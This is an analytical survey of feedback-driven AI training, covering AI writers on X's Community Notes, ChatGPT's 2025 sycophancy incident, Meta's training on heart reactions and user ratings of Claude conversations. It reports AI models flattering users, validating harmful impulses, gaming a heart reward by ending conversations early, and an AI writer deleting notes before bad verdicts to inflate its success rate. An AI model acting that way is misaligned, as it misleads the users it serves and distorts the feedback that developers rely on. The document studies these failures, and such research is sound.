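AI note-writing has grown quickly under these rules. Mantzarlis reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (November 2025) that one AI account had written 1,143 notes since the start of September, more than any other contributor. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all displayed notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

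Indicator now looks mistaken in describing this as a transfer of power to a small group of hobbyists and researchers. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. Miller and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. The Community Writer, which uses several accounts, wrote 41% of proposed notes in June and 52% of displayed ones.

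X, which owns the platform, therefore writes about half of what readers see but leaves the final decision to contributors. This resembles the game studied by Falahati and colleagues, in which an Owner filters outputs before the Public chooses among them. X designs its filters to predict contributors' choices, so the two sides' interests overlap more than in that model, but X also decides what the filters maximise.

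Outside developers can compete with CN Grok, and 19 accounts that had published notes through X's interface for AI writers were still active in June. But they may not be able to copy it. Miller and colleagues mention that X prohibits developers from using its interfaces or content to train a foundation or frontier model.

### How contributors rate AI notes

From November 2025 through January 2026, Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer, which used two language models, Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to write the notes. They didn't train either model on Community Notes ratings, although a small model that X had trained on such ratings checked the drafts. The test therefore shows how contributors react to notes from a general-purpose AI, but not what RLCF would add.

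They compared the writer's 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors. The AI notes received a larger share of helpful ratings from every political group:

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

Yet X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this mainly to timing. AI writers can't add a note to a post until enough users have flagged it, so human notes usually came first and collected more ratings (a median of 51, against 22 for AI notes). Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X displayed 27.9% of the AI notes and 27.0% of the human ones.

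The table probably overstates how much people preferred the AI notes, because different people rated different notes. When the same contributor rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time. They rated the AI note higher in about 16% of cases and the human note higher in about 13%.

The AI notes' advantage also varied with raters' politics. One of Li and Bakker's statistical models adjusts for differences between individual notes and raters. It found that AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes, on a scale from 0 to 1, among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters, who were the hardest to convince.

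*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of public data by the R Street Institute, a think tank, found that X displayed 18.0% of the 31,464 AI notes written between September 2025 and March 2026, but only 8.9% of human notes. This seems to contradict the display rates in Li and Bakker's test. The likely explanation is that AI writers choose from posts that users have flagged, while people can write about any post, including those that few contributors will see. Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, so their study is the better test of which notes raters prefer.

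The R Street Institute also reports that, among notes that received a final verdict of helpful or not helpful, 88.8% of AI notes were rated helpful, compared with 68.5% of human notes. But only 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes got a verdict. The calculation leaves out notes that failed because raters disagreed. Deleting notes before they get a bad verdict, as the Community Writer does, would also raise a writer's success rate without improving its notes.

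For the same reason, one of the study's projections seems too optimistic. It estimates that 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings would yield about 6,200 displayed notes if enough people rated them. At the 27.9% display rate that Li and Bakker found for AI notes with enough ratings, they would yield about 2,000.

When contributors rated an AI note as unhelpful, they said it was unnecessary 50.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for human notes. AI writers sometimes corrected jokes, for example by explaining where a meme character came from. X's interface encourages this because it lets AI writers submit notes only on posts they classify as misleading. Ratings can correct this error well, since contributors can easily recognise a joke. After his AI writer produced too many poor notes, one developer added a stronger satire filter, and the writer's performance improved.

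### When the two sides do not agree

After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X falsely claimed that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. Contributors wrote fifty notes correcting the claim, but DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that none of them reached agreement.

Under the bridging formula, an accurate note can fail. If left-leaning raters give a correction an average of 1.0 and right-leaning raters give it 0.3, its score in the earlier example would be 0.35, just below the threshold. The score would be the same whether the right-leaning raters had found a mistake or simply disliked the facts.

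The Straits Times' *X Community Notes fails to flag election falsehoods* (2026) reports a wider test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard collected X posts with false claims about the November 2026 midterm elections and found that 93.1% had no displayed note, while only 13 had one. The result shows poor coverage of election falsehoods, but the report doesn't give the reasons. Some posts may have lacked a good proposed note or enough ratings, so it's unclear how much of the problem comes from bridging.

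On Election Day in 2024, Poynter (2024) found that 29% of the fact-checkable posts in its sample had a displayed note. The two studies chose their posts differently, so the lower figure in 2026 doesn't show that coverage got worse.

DiResta's experience also points to a shortage of evidence. The AI writer in the October essay looked for election rumours, but many official election websites block automated visitors. It therefore often had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish what an official had already said, a problem that better training on ratings would not solve.

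AI may help somewhat with divided subjects. In the R Street Institute's data, X displayed 15.8% of AI notes on politics and 5.7% of human ones, although here too the AI and human writers chose different posts. According to the study, this help is limited because X's software blocks notes whose early support comes too heavily from one side, even if most raters like them.

Training on past results could widen this gap in coverage. The Notable Post Model learns from whether a post got a displayed note, so a post about a disputed election that got fifty accurate notes, none displayed, counts as not worth writing about. The Community Writer may then learn to skip similar posts, and its quota also favors skipping them. Fewer proposed notes would mean fewer chances of finding wording that both sides accept, and the next round of data would contain even fewer successes on the subject.

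This would be entrenchment, but so far it is an inference from the design. Miller and colleagues don't report which subjects the model skips, but they do report that its filtering reduced coverage of posts with a displayed human note from 73.4% to 55.8% in the largest list of posts. People can still write notes on any post the AI skips, and 30% of posts with a displayed note in June had no AI proposal.

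Community Notes had limited coverage of contested news even before AI began writing notes. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* sorted about 27,000 notes by subject and found that fewer than half were about hard news, with 22% on politics and conflict.

### Errors that both sides share

Bridging removes approval that depends on a rater's side, but it keeps errors that both sides share. Suppose a note deserves a score of 0.30, but raters of every viewpoint rate it more favorably because it sounds confident, which raises its score to 0.45, and the note appears. The formula counts the extra 0.15 as helpfulness because people who usually disagree agree about it.

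The formula also gives little weight to disagreements that cut across the main political divide. Suppose a small religious group makes up 5% of the raters on each side and unanimously rejects a note that everyone else rates at 0.75. With the numbers from the earlier example, the note's score falls only from 0.45 to about 0.41, so X would still display it. The system is designed to prevent one political side from overruling the other, but a small group with members on both sides can still be outvoted.

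Raters may also be unable to check a note's claims. AI notes in the R Street Institute's data cited 2.2 links on average, compared with 1.4 for human notes, and raters were somewhat more likely to praise the AI notes' sources. Good sources are a reason to trust a note, but a rater who doesn't open the links can't tell whether they support it. An AI trained on such ratings could learn to add impressive citations instead of checking facts.

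None of the comparisons between AI and human notes measured accuracy directly. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and others that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. That is encouraging for human notes on a subject with plenty of published evidence, but the study came out before X allowed AI to write notes.

AI writers make factual errors. Columbia Journalism Review found an AI-written note that called President Trump a "private citizen", which contributors kept from appearing. Another AI writer wrongly denied that a video of the "No Kings" protests against Trump was from 2025, and later posted a correction. These cases don't establish an error rate, but the first shows that raters can catch a mistake about something widely known.

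The Community Writer's Screenshot Rejector could catch errors that raters miss. It compares images of a post with images of the pages that the draft note cites. For example, if the note says that a photograph comes from an earlier event, the cited page must contain the same photograph. This check relies on evidence from outside the loop instead of predicted approval, although an AI still judges the match.

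### Volunteers and organised rating

The people who rate notes are a small and unusual part of X's users. Contributors need an account that has been active for at least six months, a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). They also have to volunteer, and they choose which notes to rate. Bridging balances the opinions of left-leaning and right-leaning contributors, but it can't include the opinions of users who never sign up. Politically moderate contributors may differ from moderate users who have no interest in fact-checking.

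A 2024 version of Community Notes' *Contributor scores* explains that the system then narrows the group further by excluding raters with poor records from the second round of scoring. A note writer's score is the share of their notes rated helpful overall minus five times the share rated unhelpful. A writer with 10% helpful notes and 3% unhelpful ones gets −0.05, which is below the minimum of zero, so their ratings don't count in that round. This helps to remove vandals, but it also favours people whose notes already appeal to both sides and may exclude honest contributors who often write about divisive subjects.

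Organised groups can try to change a note's status. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached helpful status in about three hours. The account that had made the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful. About a day later, the note had lost its helpful status. The timing suggests that the appeal worked but doesn't prove it. Researchers found at least twenty other such appeals by two channels.

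Bridging protects much better against a campaign to display a bad note than against one to hide a good note, because a note needs approval from both sides to be displayed, while enough disapproval from one side can hide it. In the earlier example, if a campaign lowered the right-leaning average for the broadly accepted note from 0.70 to 0.40, the note's score would fall from 0.45 to 0.30 and it would no longer be displayed, even though the left-leaning ratings hadn't changed.

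X's guide to Community Notes describes checking a note's ratings against ratings from a sampled population. Ordinary ratings come from whoever finds a note and decides to rate it. With sampling, the system chooses whom to ask, so an organised group can't simply turn up in large numbers. X can then compare a note's score from the sample with its score from everyone else. A large difference would suggest that the note's usual raters are unrepresentative.

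The R Street Institute counted about 1.4 million people in Community Notes' enrolment records. If X invited 100 of them at random to rate a note, an average of fewer than 0.1 would belong to an organised group of 1,000. Even if every invited member of the group responded and only one in ten of the others did, the group would provide less than 1% of the ratings on average.

How much bias this removes depends on whom X samples. Sampling contributors corrects for bias in which contributors choose to rate a note, but not for bias in who becomes a contributor. Sampling from all of X's users would address both, as long as enough of them replied. Neither kind of sample would correct an error that most people share, or produce agreement where the two sides really disagree.

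### Whether the loop is getting better

Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes displayed each day has risen by 86% since X admitted AI writers. This is strong evidence that the system now produces more notes that contributors accept, but not that the AI has improved, because the number would also have risen if the AI had written more notes of the same quality.

If feedback improves AI notes, the success rate of comparable notes should rise over time. In the R Street Institute's data, X displayed between 17.5% and 20.2% of AI notes each month from October 2025 to February 2026, with no clear rise. AI writers also greatly increased their output in those months and may have moved on to harder posts, so the steady rate is consistent with either no improvement or some improvement hidden by these changes.

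X could run a better test because the Community Writer drafts notes with both CN Grok, which had extra training on Community Notes data, and the ordinary Grok 4.20. On a random 10% of posts, it could submit both models' notes if both passed the filters. Comparing the notes' ratings would help show what training on community feedback adds, and independent fact-checkers could judge whether the training also makes notes more accurate. Miller and colleagues don't report either comparison.

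The evidence on uniform style is also indirect. AI notes were longer than human notes in both outside studies. In Li and Bakker's test, AI notes cited the news agency Reuters nearly five times as often as human notes did, and posts on X less than a quarter as often. The Community Writer also uses one small model to pick the best of up to three drafts from each of its language models, which probably favours similar wording, but it submits a second note on a post only if that note differs meaningfully from the first. The length and citation figures show that AI notes differ from human ones, but not that they are becoming more alike. Researchers could measure that month by month, since the text of the notes is public.

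## User ratings in deployed chat assistants

People who use a chat assistant rate answers to their own questions, often about their own lives, whereas Community Notes contributors rate notes that other people will read. There is also no bridging rule to check whether anyone else would approve of the answers. User ratings can therefore reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days.

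### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), is longer and describes the training and testing.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to OpenAI's existing training signals. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably increased the shift toward sycophancy. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so generally.

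A new reward signal can outweigh an old one even if the old one's scores don't change. Suppose the main reward scores an honest correction 1 point above flattery, and the thumbs reward scores flattery 2 points above the correction. If the thumbs reward has 10% of the total weight, the correction leads by 0.7 points. If it has 40%, flattery leads by 0.2 points. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish its weights.

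OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. The company chose to rely on the users' approval over the testers' impressions.

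The A/B test's measures included thumbs ratings, which had also been part of the training. Such a test can show that training raised approval, but not whether the approval was warranted.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, and it was also validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

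Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

OpenAI's account is good evidence of what the company did, especially its embarrassing admission that it released the model despite testers' doubts. Its causal explanation is less well supported, because OpenAI calls it an early assessment and published neither measurements of sycophancy nor a comparison with the same update without the thumbs reward. The two posts also describe the ratings differently. The first presents them as a routine part of training, and the second presents the thumbs reward as an addition in this update. These descriptions could both be true if OpenAI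 had previously used the ratings in some other way. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took the reward to be new and thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. The episode shows that users' approval can lead a company to release a sycophantic model, but it doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from their ratings.

### How a slight preference for agreement grows

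Researchers had already suspected that human feedback encourages sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out how training on such a preference affects a model.

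Suppose a model agrees with users' false beliefs 30% of the time and corrects them otherwise, and raters choose the agreeing answer in 52% of comparisons. The reward model then scores agreement 0.08 higher than correction. RLHF with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.08/β). After training, the model agrees 32% of the time if β is 1, 49% if β is 0.1, and 96% if β is 0.02, even though the raters were nearly indifferent.

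For answers with many different scores, Shapira and colleagues prove that the share of agreeing answers changes by

p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / M.

Here p is the share before training, and M is the average of e^(score/β) over all the model's answers. M₁ is the same average over only the agreeing answers, and M₀ is the average over only the correcting ones. If the model has learned a fact so well that it almost never agrees with the mistake, p × (1 − p) is close to zero and moderate training changes the share only slightly.

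Whether training on user ratings makes a model agree with users more or less often can depend on how strong the training is. Suppose a model corrects the user half the time and otherwise picks evenly among ten agreeing answers. Raters prefer nine of these to the correction 57% of the time, but prefer the tenth, an absurd answer, only 3% of the time. The absurd answer lowers the average score for agreement to slightly below the correction's, so very light training (β = 10) makes agreement a little rarer. Stronger training removes most of the absurd answers and makes the other nine more common, so agreement rises to 54% at β = 1 and 94% at β = 0.1. A trial run with light training could therefore falsely reassure developers.

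Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score replies that agree with a mistaken user above replies that correct the mistake. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies of each kind. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of many replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. In the comparison they report, the model was more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before it.

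Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is β × log(M₁/M₀), which in the first example is 0.08, equal to the raters' bias. The model would still agree 30% of the time, because the penalty prevents amplification but does not reduce existing sycophancy. Developers would also need software that can reliably tell when an answer agrees with the user and when the user is wrong, or they would also penalise agreement with users who are right. The researchers did not train a model with this penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

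They also conjecture that sycophancy is worse when people rate answers to their own questions. Someone with a mistaken belief will tend to regard agreement with it as correct, whereas a paid worker rating someone else's conversation may not share the belief. Thumbs ratings nearly always come from the person who asked the question. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture, but if it is right, live ratings encourage sycophancy more than the paid comparisons they supplement.

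*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further, arguing that no amount of preference data can remove the problem because agreement with the rater is correlated with perceived quality in any comparison of answers. More ratings of the same kind won't correct a systematic bias, but better ratings might, such as those from people who did not write the question and have checked the facts.

### Whether users notice sycophancy

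*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. In one case, somebody asked whether it was okay to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular reply on Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intentions and blamed the park. According to The Decoder, even the least sycophantic model was far above the human rate.

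Reddit's most popular replies may be blunter than a friend's advice, which would make them an imperfect point of comparison. The study first appeared as a preprint in October 2025, so its figures describe models that are now more than a year old and can't be used to rank current ones.

In experiments with 2,405 people, a single exchange with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair the relationship. The 2025 preprint of the same paper reports that participants still rated the quality of the sycophantic answers 9% higher. Fortune (2026) reports that they rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers about equally objective.

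*What Users Cannot See* (2026) tested more directly whether people notice such differences in replies to people seeking emotional support. Trained experts marked where a reply endorsed what the person had said. Untrained raters, deciding by majority vote, caught only 60% of the endorsements that both experts had found. Replies in the style of a friend contained more endorsement than replies in the style of a therapist and did less to help the person see the situation differently, yet the raters found the two styles about equally helpful. In this study, people's ratings didn't reward endorsement, but developers couldn't have used them to detect it either.

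### Who rates, and how often

Users rarely rate a chat assistant's responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of use of a programming assistant inside Google. The 372 developers in the sample had about 6,300 conversations and used the thumbs buttons in about 120 of them, or 2%. They rated 0.6% of individual turns. On Meta's general chatbot, about one message in a thousand receives a heart, the reaction labelled "Love", according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

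When so few people leave ratings, a small difference in who leaves them can produce a large participation bias. People seem to rate mostly when they feel strongly. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), about 5,000 ratings of an assistant for recipes and DIY clustered at one and five stars. The average rating was 4.17 from people who finished a task and 3.05 from people who never started one.

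Heavy users may also be more willing to give feedback. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a long survey about chat assistants, found that 81% of those who finished it were daily users, compared with 29% of those who stopped partway. The two groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with ChatGPT, although only 20 of those who stopped partway rated it. A long survey also takes far more effort than clicking a thumbs button, so these results may not apply to thumbs ratings.

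The mix of raters can shift as a model improves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, found that the share of rated Claude conversations in which the AI might be undermining a person's judgment grew during 2025. One of several possible explanations they consider is that people had fewer simple failures to complain about, so personal conversations made up more of the remaining feedback. If so, the feedback would change even if people kept using Claude in the same way.

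These studies show that few users leave ratings and that those who do are probably unusual. They leave open which way the ratings are biased, because nobody asked the users who left none what they would have preferred.

### Reading satisfaction from behaviour

Developers can infer ratings from what users do next instead of relying on users to volunteer them. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the tone of each follow-up message, reasoning that a programmer who writes "this doesn't work" is also rating the previous answer. This gave a positive or negative signal on about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as the thumbs buttons. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and their labels matched the model's 75% of the time.

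The new signal has its own bias. About 7% of turns were negative and only 1% positive, probably because people have to point out a mistake to get it fixed but gain nothing by saying thank you. The signal also measures users' perceptions, as Nam and colleagues acknowledge, so a programmer's satisfaction with subtly wrong code counts as a success.

Return visits are a limited guide to lasting satisfaction. The correlation between a programmer's average tone in one month and whether they returned the next was only 0.15, so tone accounted for about 2% of the variation. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that people whose share of heart reactions on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. Neither result shows that better answers brought people back, since people who already like a product are more likely both to praise it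 and to return. Some people also return to work tools because they have no alternative.

### Training on hearts

Han and colleagues then trained Meta's model on the hearts. They built a reward model that predicts whether an answer will receive one, and combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They tested versions with different weightings of the reward models on live users.

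| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in every turn to users who had not finished. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

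The reward model predicted hearts well, with a correlation of 0.95 between its predictions and the actual rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The problem was that hearts are a poor measure of whether an answer is true. Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals.

In absolute terms, the 28% gain was a rise from about 1,000 to 1,280 hearts per million messages. To get those 280 extra hearts, the company changed the answers that everybody received, including the great majority who never react.

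### Fifteen versions of a companion

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from another team at Meta, describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team aimed to increase engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people use the characters. Seven of the eight versions it tested after the public launch increased engagement, and one raised how much people used the characters by 19.4%.

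The team tried predicting thumbs-up reactions and whether a user would continue the conversation, and concluded that neither prediction was safe to use directly as a reward. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to clarifying questions, so the reward discouraged the model from asking them. At Cursor, the reward had encouraged too many questions. Users also gave thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when flattery is common, and Nie and colleagues connect this to ChatGPT's sycophancy. The share of positive reactions also varied with the purpose of the chat, so a reward model could score well by detecting romantic role-play instead of evaluating the answer.

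Meta therefore made paid annotators' comparisons the main reward and used the predicted reactions only to help select training examples. Even so, the amount of engagement fell by 2.9% in live use of the twelfth version. The reward model had scored that version above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from users, an unusually high figure, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. The team interpreted this as overoptimisation and now tries to keep such win rates below 65%.

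Nie and colleagues call their process "stable and convergent" because faults such as needless refusals and too many emojis rose in some versions and later fell. They fell because engineers were tracking them and changed the training when they got worse. The paper's response measures don't include sycophancy. Over the 15 versions, the share of answers with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60% while preachy answers became rarer, and the team counts both changes as improvements. They may well be, but a model becoming more sycophantic could produce the same figures.

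One of their experiments shows how a habit can survive after developers correct the reward. They removed all emojis from the answers before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model imitated earlier turns in its training conversations. When those conversations come from an earlier version of the model, its habits pass to the next version without being rewarded.

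### Approval and regret

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues used software to search more than 500,000 user-rated Claude conversations for those that might leave the user with false beliefs, or in which the user handed a moral judgment or a personal decision to the AI. Users gave all three kinds a thumbs-up more often than average.

The researchers then looked at conversations with signs of actual harm. Approval was still above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was far below average when users had acted on Claude's advice, for example by sending a message it had drafted, and the outcome showed signs of harm. Many of these users said they regretted it. This suggests that users give lower ratings when they recognise the harm by the time they rate, but can rate a conversation highly if it left them with a false belief they still hold.

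Such conversations are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Users rated whole conversations, so the ratings don't show whether they would have preferred a different answer at any particular point.

To see whether users' approval of these conversations carries over into training, Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invite the AI to take over someone's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select among them. Selecting from more answers neither raised nor lowered the rate of harmful ones by much. Training a reward model on broader aims may therefore prevent most of the increase in harmful answers that optimising for approval alone might cause,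 but this model didn't make such answers much rarer. The prompts were artificial and the software that graded the answers was inconsistent, so the result is only a rough guide.

### What paid raters miss

The argument for using live feedback is that paid raters have biases too. Han and colleagues argue that paid raters apply guidelines written by researchers, which may not match what millions of users want. Paid raters also see only the conversations that someone chose to show them.

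In Meta's character chats, users who wrote in Hindi often got replies in English, and the reward model made this worse because it scored English replies to Hindi prompts above Hindi ones. The team collected failures from live conversations and gathered extra comparisons to correct the reward model. On a difficult test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. Needless refusals in users' conversations also fell, from over 20% to under 5%.

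Live conversations also keep the training current. A reward model that Meta trained on comparisons collected up to September 2024 agreed with annotators 72.5% of the time on that month's data, but only 56% to 58% of the time on batches from the next three months. In interactive chats, it barely beat chance on the later batches. In another test, Meta trained one model on prompts from conversations with the latest version and another on prompts from conversations with older versions. The first produced 10.6% more engagement among active users.

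Developers can get most of these benefits by studying what users do and where the model fails, without rewarding the model for every thumbs-up. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a developer can read the conversation to find the fault. Nam and colleagues similarly propose using the tone of follow-up messages to pick out conversations for closer study. This approach misses cases in which the user was pleased with a wrong answer. To find those, developers need to check a random sample of conversations, including ones that nobody complained about.

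## Public consultations and rules revised from community input

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked one answer, but not what rule the user wants the assistant to follow. Developers can ask people about rules directly, and they can choose whom to ask, which in principle avoids the participation bias of voluntary ratings. Somebody still has to turn the responses into written rules and decide which ones to adopt.

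### A constitution from public votes

In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran a public consultation called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, an online platform, to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. Polis groups people who vote alike, and the organisers kept statements with support across the groups, which is a form of bridging. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as principles for constitutional AI.

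The public's constitution overlapped by about half with the one Anthropic was using at the time, and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. Anthropic trained one model on each document. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's version showed less social bias on a test about stereotypes.

The organisers left out statements that divided the groups, such as one that AI should prioritise marginalised communities and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. The document therefore gives little guidance on the conflicts people care about most. When those values conflict, the response of a model trained on it will depend on the rest of its training. Anthropic didn't replace Claude's constitution with the public one, but it later added a principle about disability rights that came from the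 project.

### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec, its equivalent of a constitution, describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a consultation with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Roughly a third were in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Without reading the Spec itself, each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, and explained their choices.

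OpenAI compared these rankings with the Spec by having a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses by the Spec's rules. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker support for the Spec than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model was earlier trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Where the Spec is vague, the model may have agreed with participants because it chose what people usually like. Running the same model without the Spec would help show how much of the agreement comes from the Spec.

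OpenAI tried two ways of turning the rankings into rules. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording, and kept whatever brought the ranking model closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, such as how much participants would value recognising indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher can't read the responses of a million people.

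The automated method shares a weakness with reward models. It selects wording for its effect on one model's rankings, and the same wording may affect another model's rankings differently. OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, so it doesn't know whether they would have approved.

According to *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the project by the consultancy OwnYourAI, one adopted change clarified the rule on political persuasion. The new wording lets models write political content for a broad audience about any politician, party or campaign, as long as the content doesn't manipulate people by exploiting their individual or demographic characteristics. Many participants supported two bolder proposals, one to allow more tailored political content and the other to allow erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI set both aside. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model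 Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account.

On this evidence, the participants had most influence when they asked for something close to existing policy. OpenAI has a reasonable defence for overruling them, because the participants judged one response at a time. Someone may see no harm in one message written to persuade one voter, but a company has to consider the effect of millions of them. However, the participants had no chance to respond to this argument, and OpenAI alone decided that it outweighed their view. Like the Owner in Falahati and colleagues' game, OpenAI filters which of the public's preferences take effect.

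### Who takes part and how their answers count

For PRISM, a dataset published in 2024, Kirk and colleagues asked about 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models and rate the responses. They linked the ratings to information about each participant and found that the ranking of the models depended on which participants they included.

Changing the mix of people sampled can change which model wins, even if no one changes their mind. Suppose 70% of people in one country prefer model A to model B, but only 40% in another do. A sample drawn equally from both countries gives A 55% support. A sample with one fifth from the first country and four fifths from the second gives A 46%, so B wins.

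OpenAI's consultation was too small to measure such differences for individual prompts. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by OpenAI researchers, reports an average of about 17 participants per prompt. Even in a random sample, an estimate of 50% support from 17 people has a standard error of 12 percentage points. About six of the 17 would live in the United States, leaving 11 to represent the other 18 countries.

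*CoVal* looks at the reasons behind the rankings. For each prompt, participants rated criteria for a good response on a scale from −10 to 10 and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. Hitzig and colleagues published this full version and a short one that keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt.

The short version loses some of the disagreement. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny (marriage of one man to several wives) in rural Senegal. The full version has positive ratings both for avoiding religious commentary unless the user asks for it and for including the Islamic context, but the short version keeps neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects participants' dominant views.

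The full version keeps minority criteria, but its scoring formula can give one person a lot of weight. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10. When a participant adds a criterion, only that participant rates it, so a single rating of 10 gives it the same weight as an average of 5 from 16 people.

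In a test of the criteria on new responses to 140 prompts, 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones, from 31 countries, ranked three responses to each prompt they saw. Both original and new participants preferred the response with the higher *CoVal* score in slightly more than 60% of individual comparisons. The scores matched the group's average ordering for about 75% of pairs. The criteria therefore predict the average much better than they predict individual choices, as one would expect if averaging hides a lot of disagreement.

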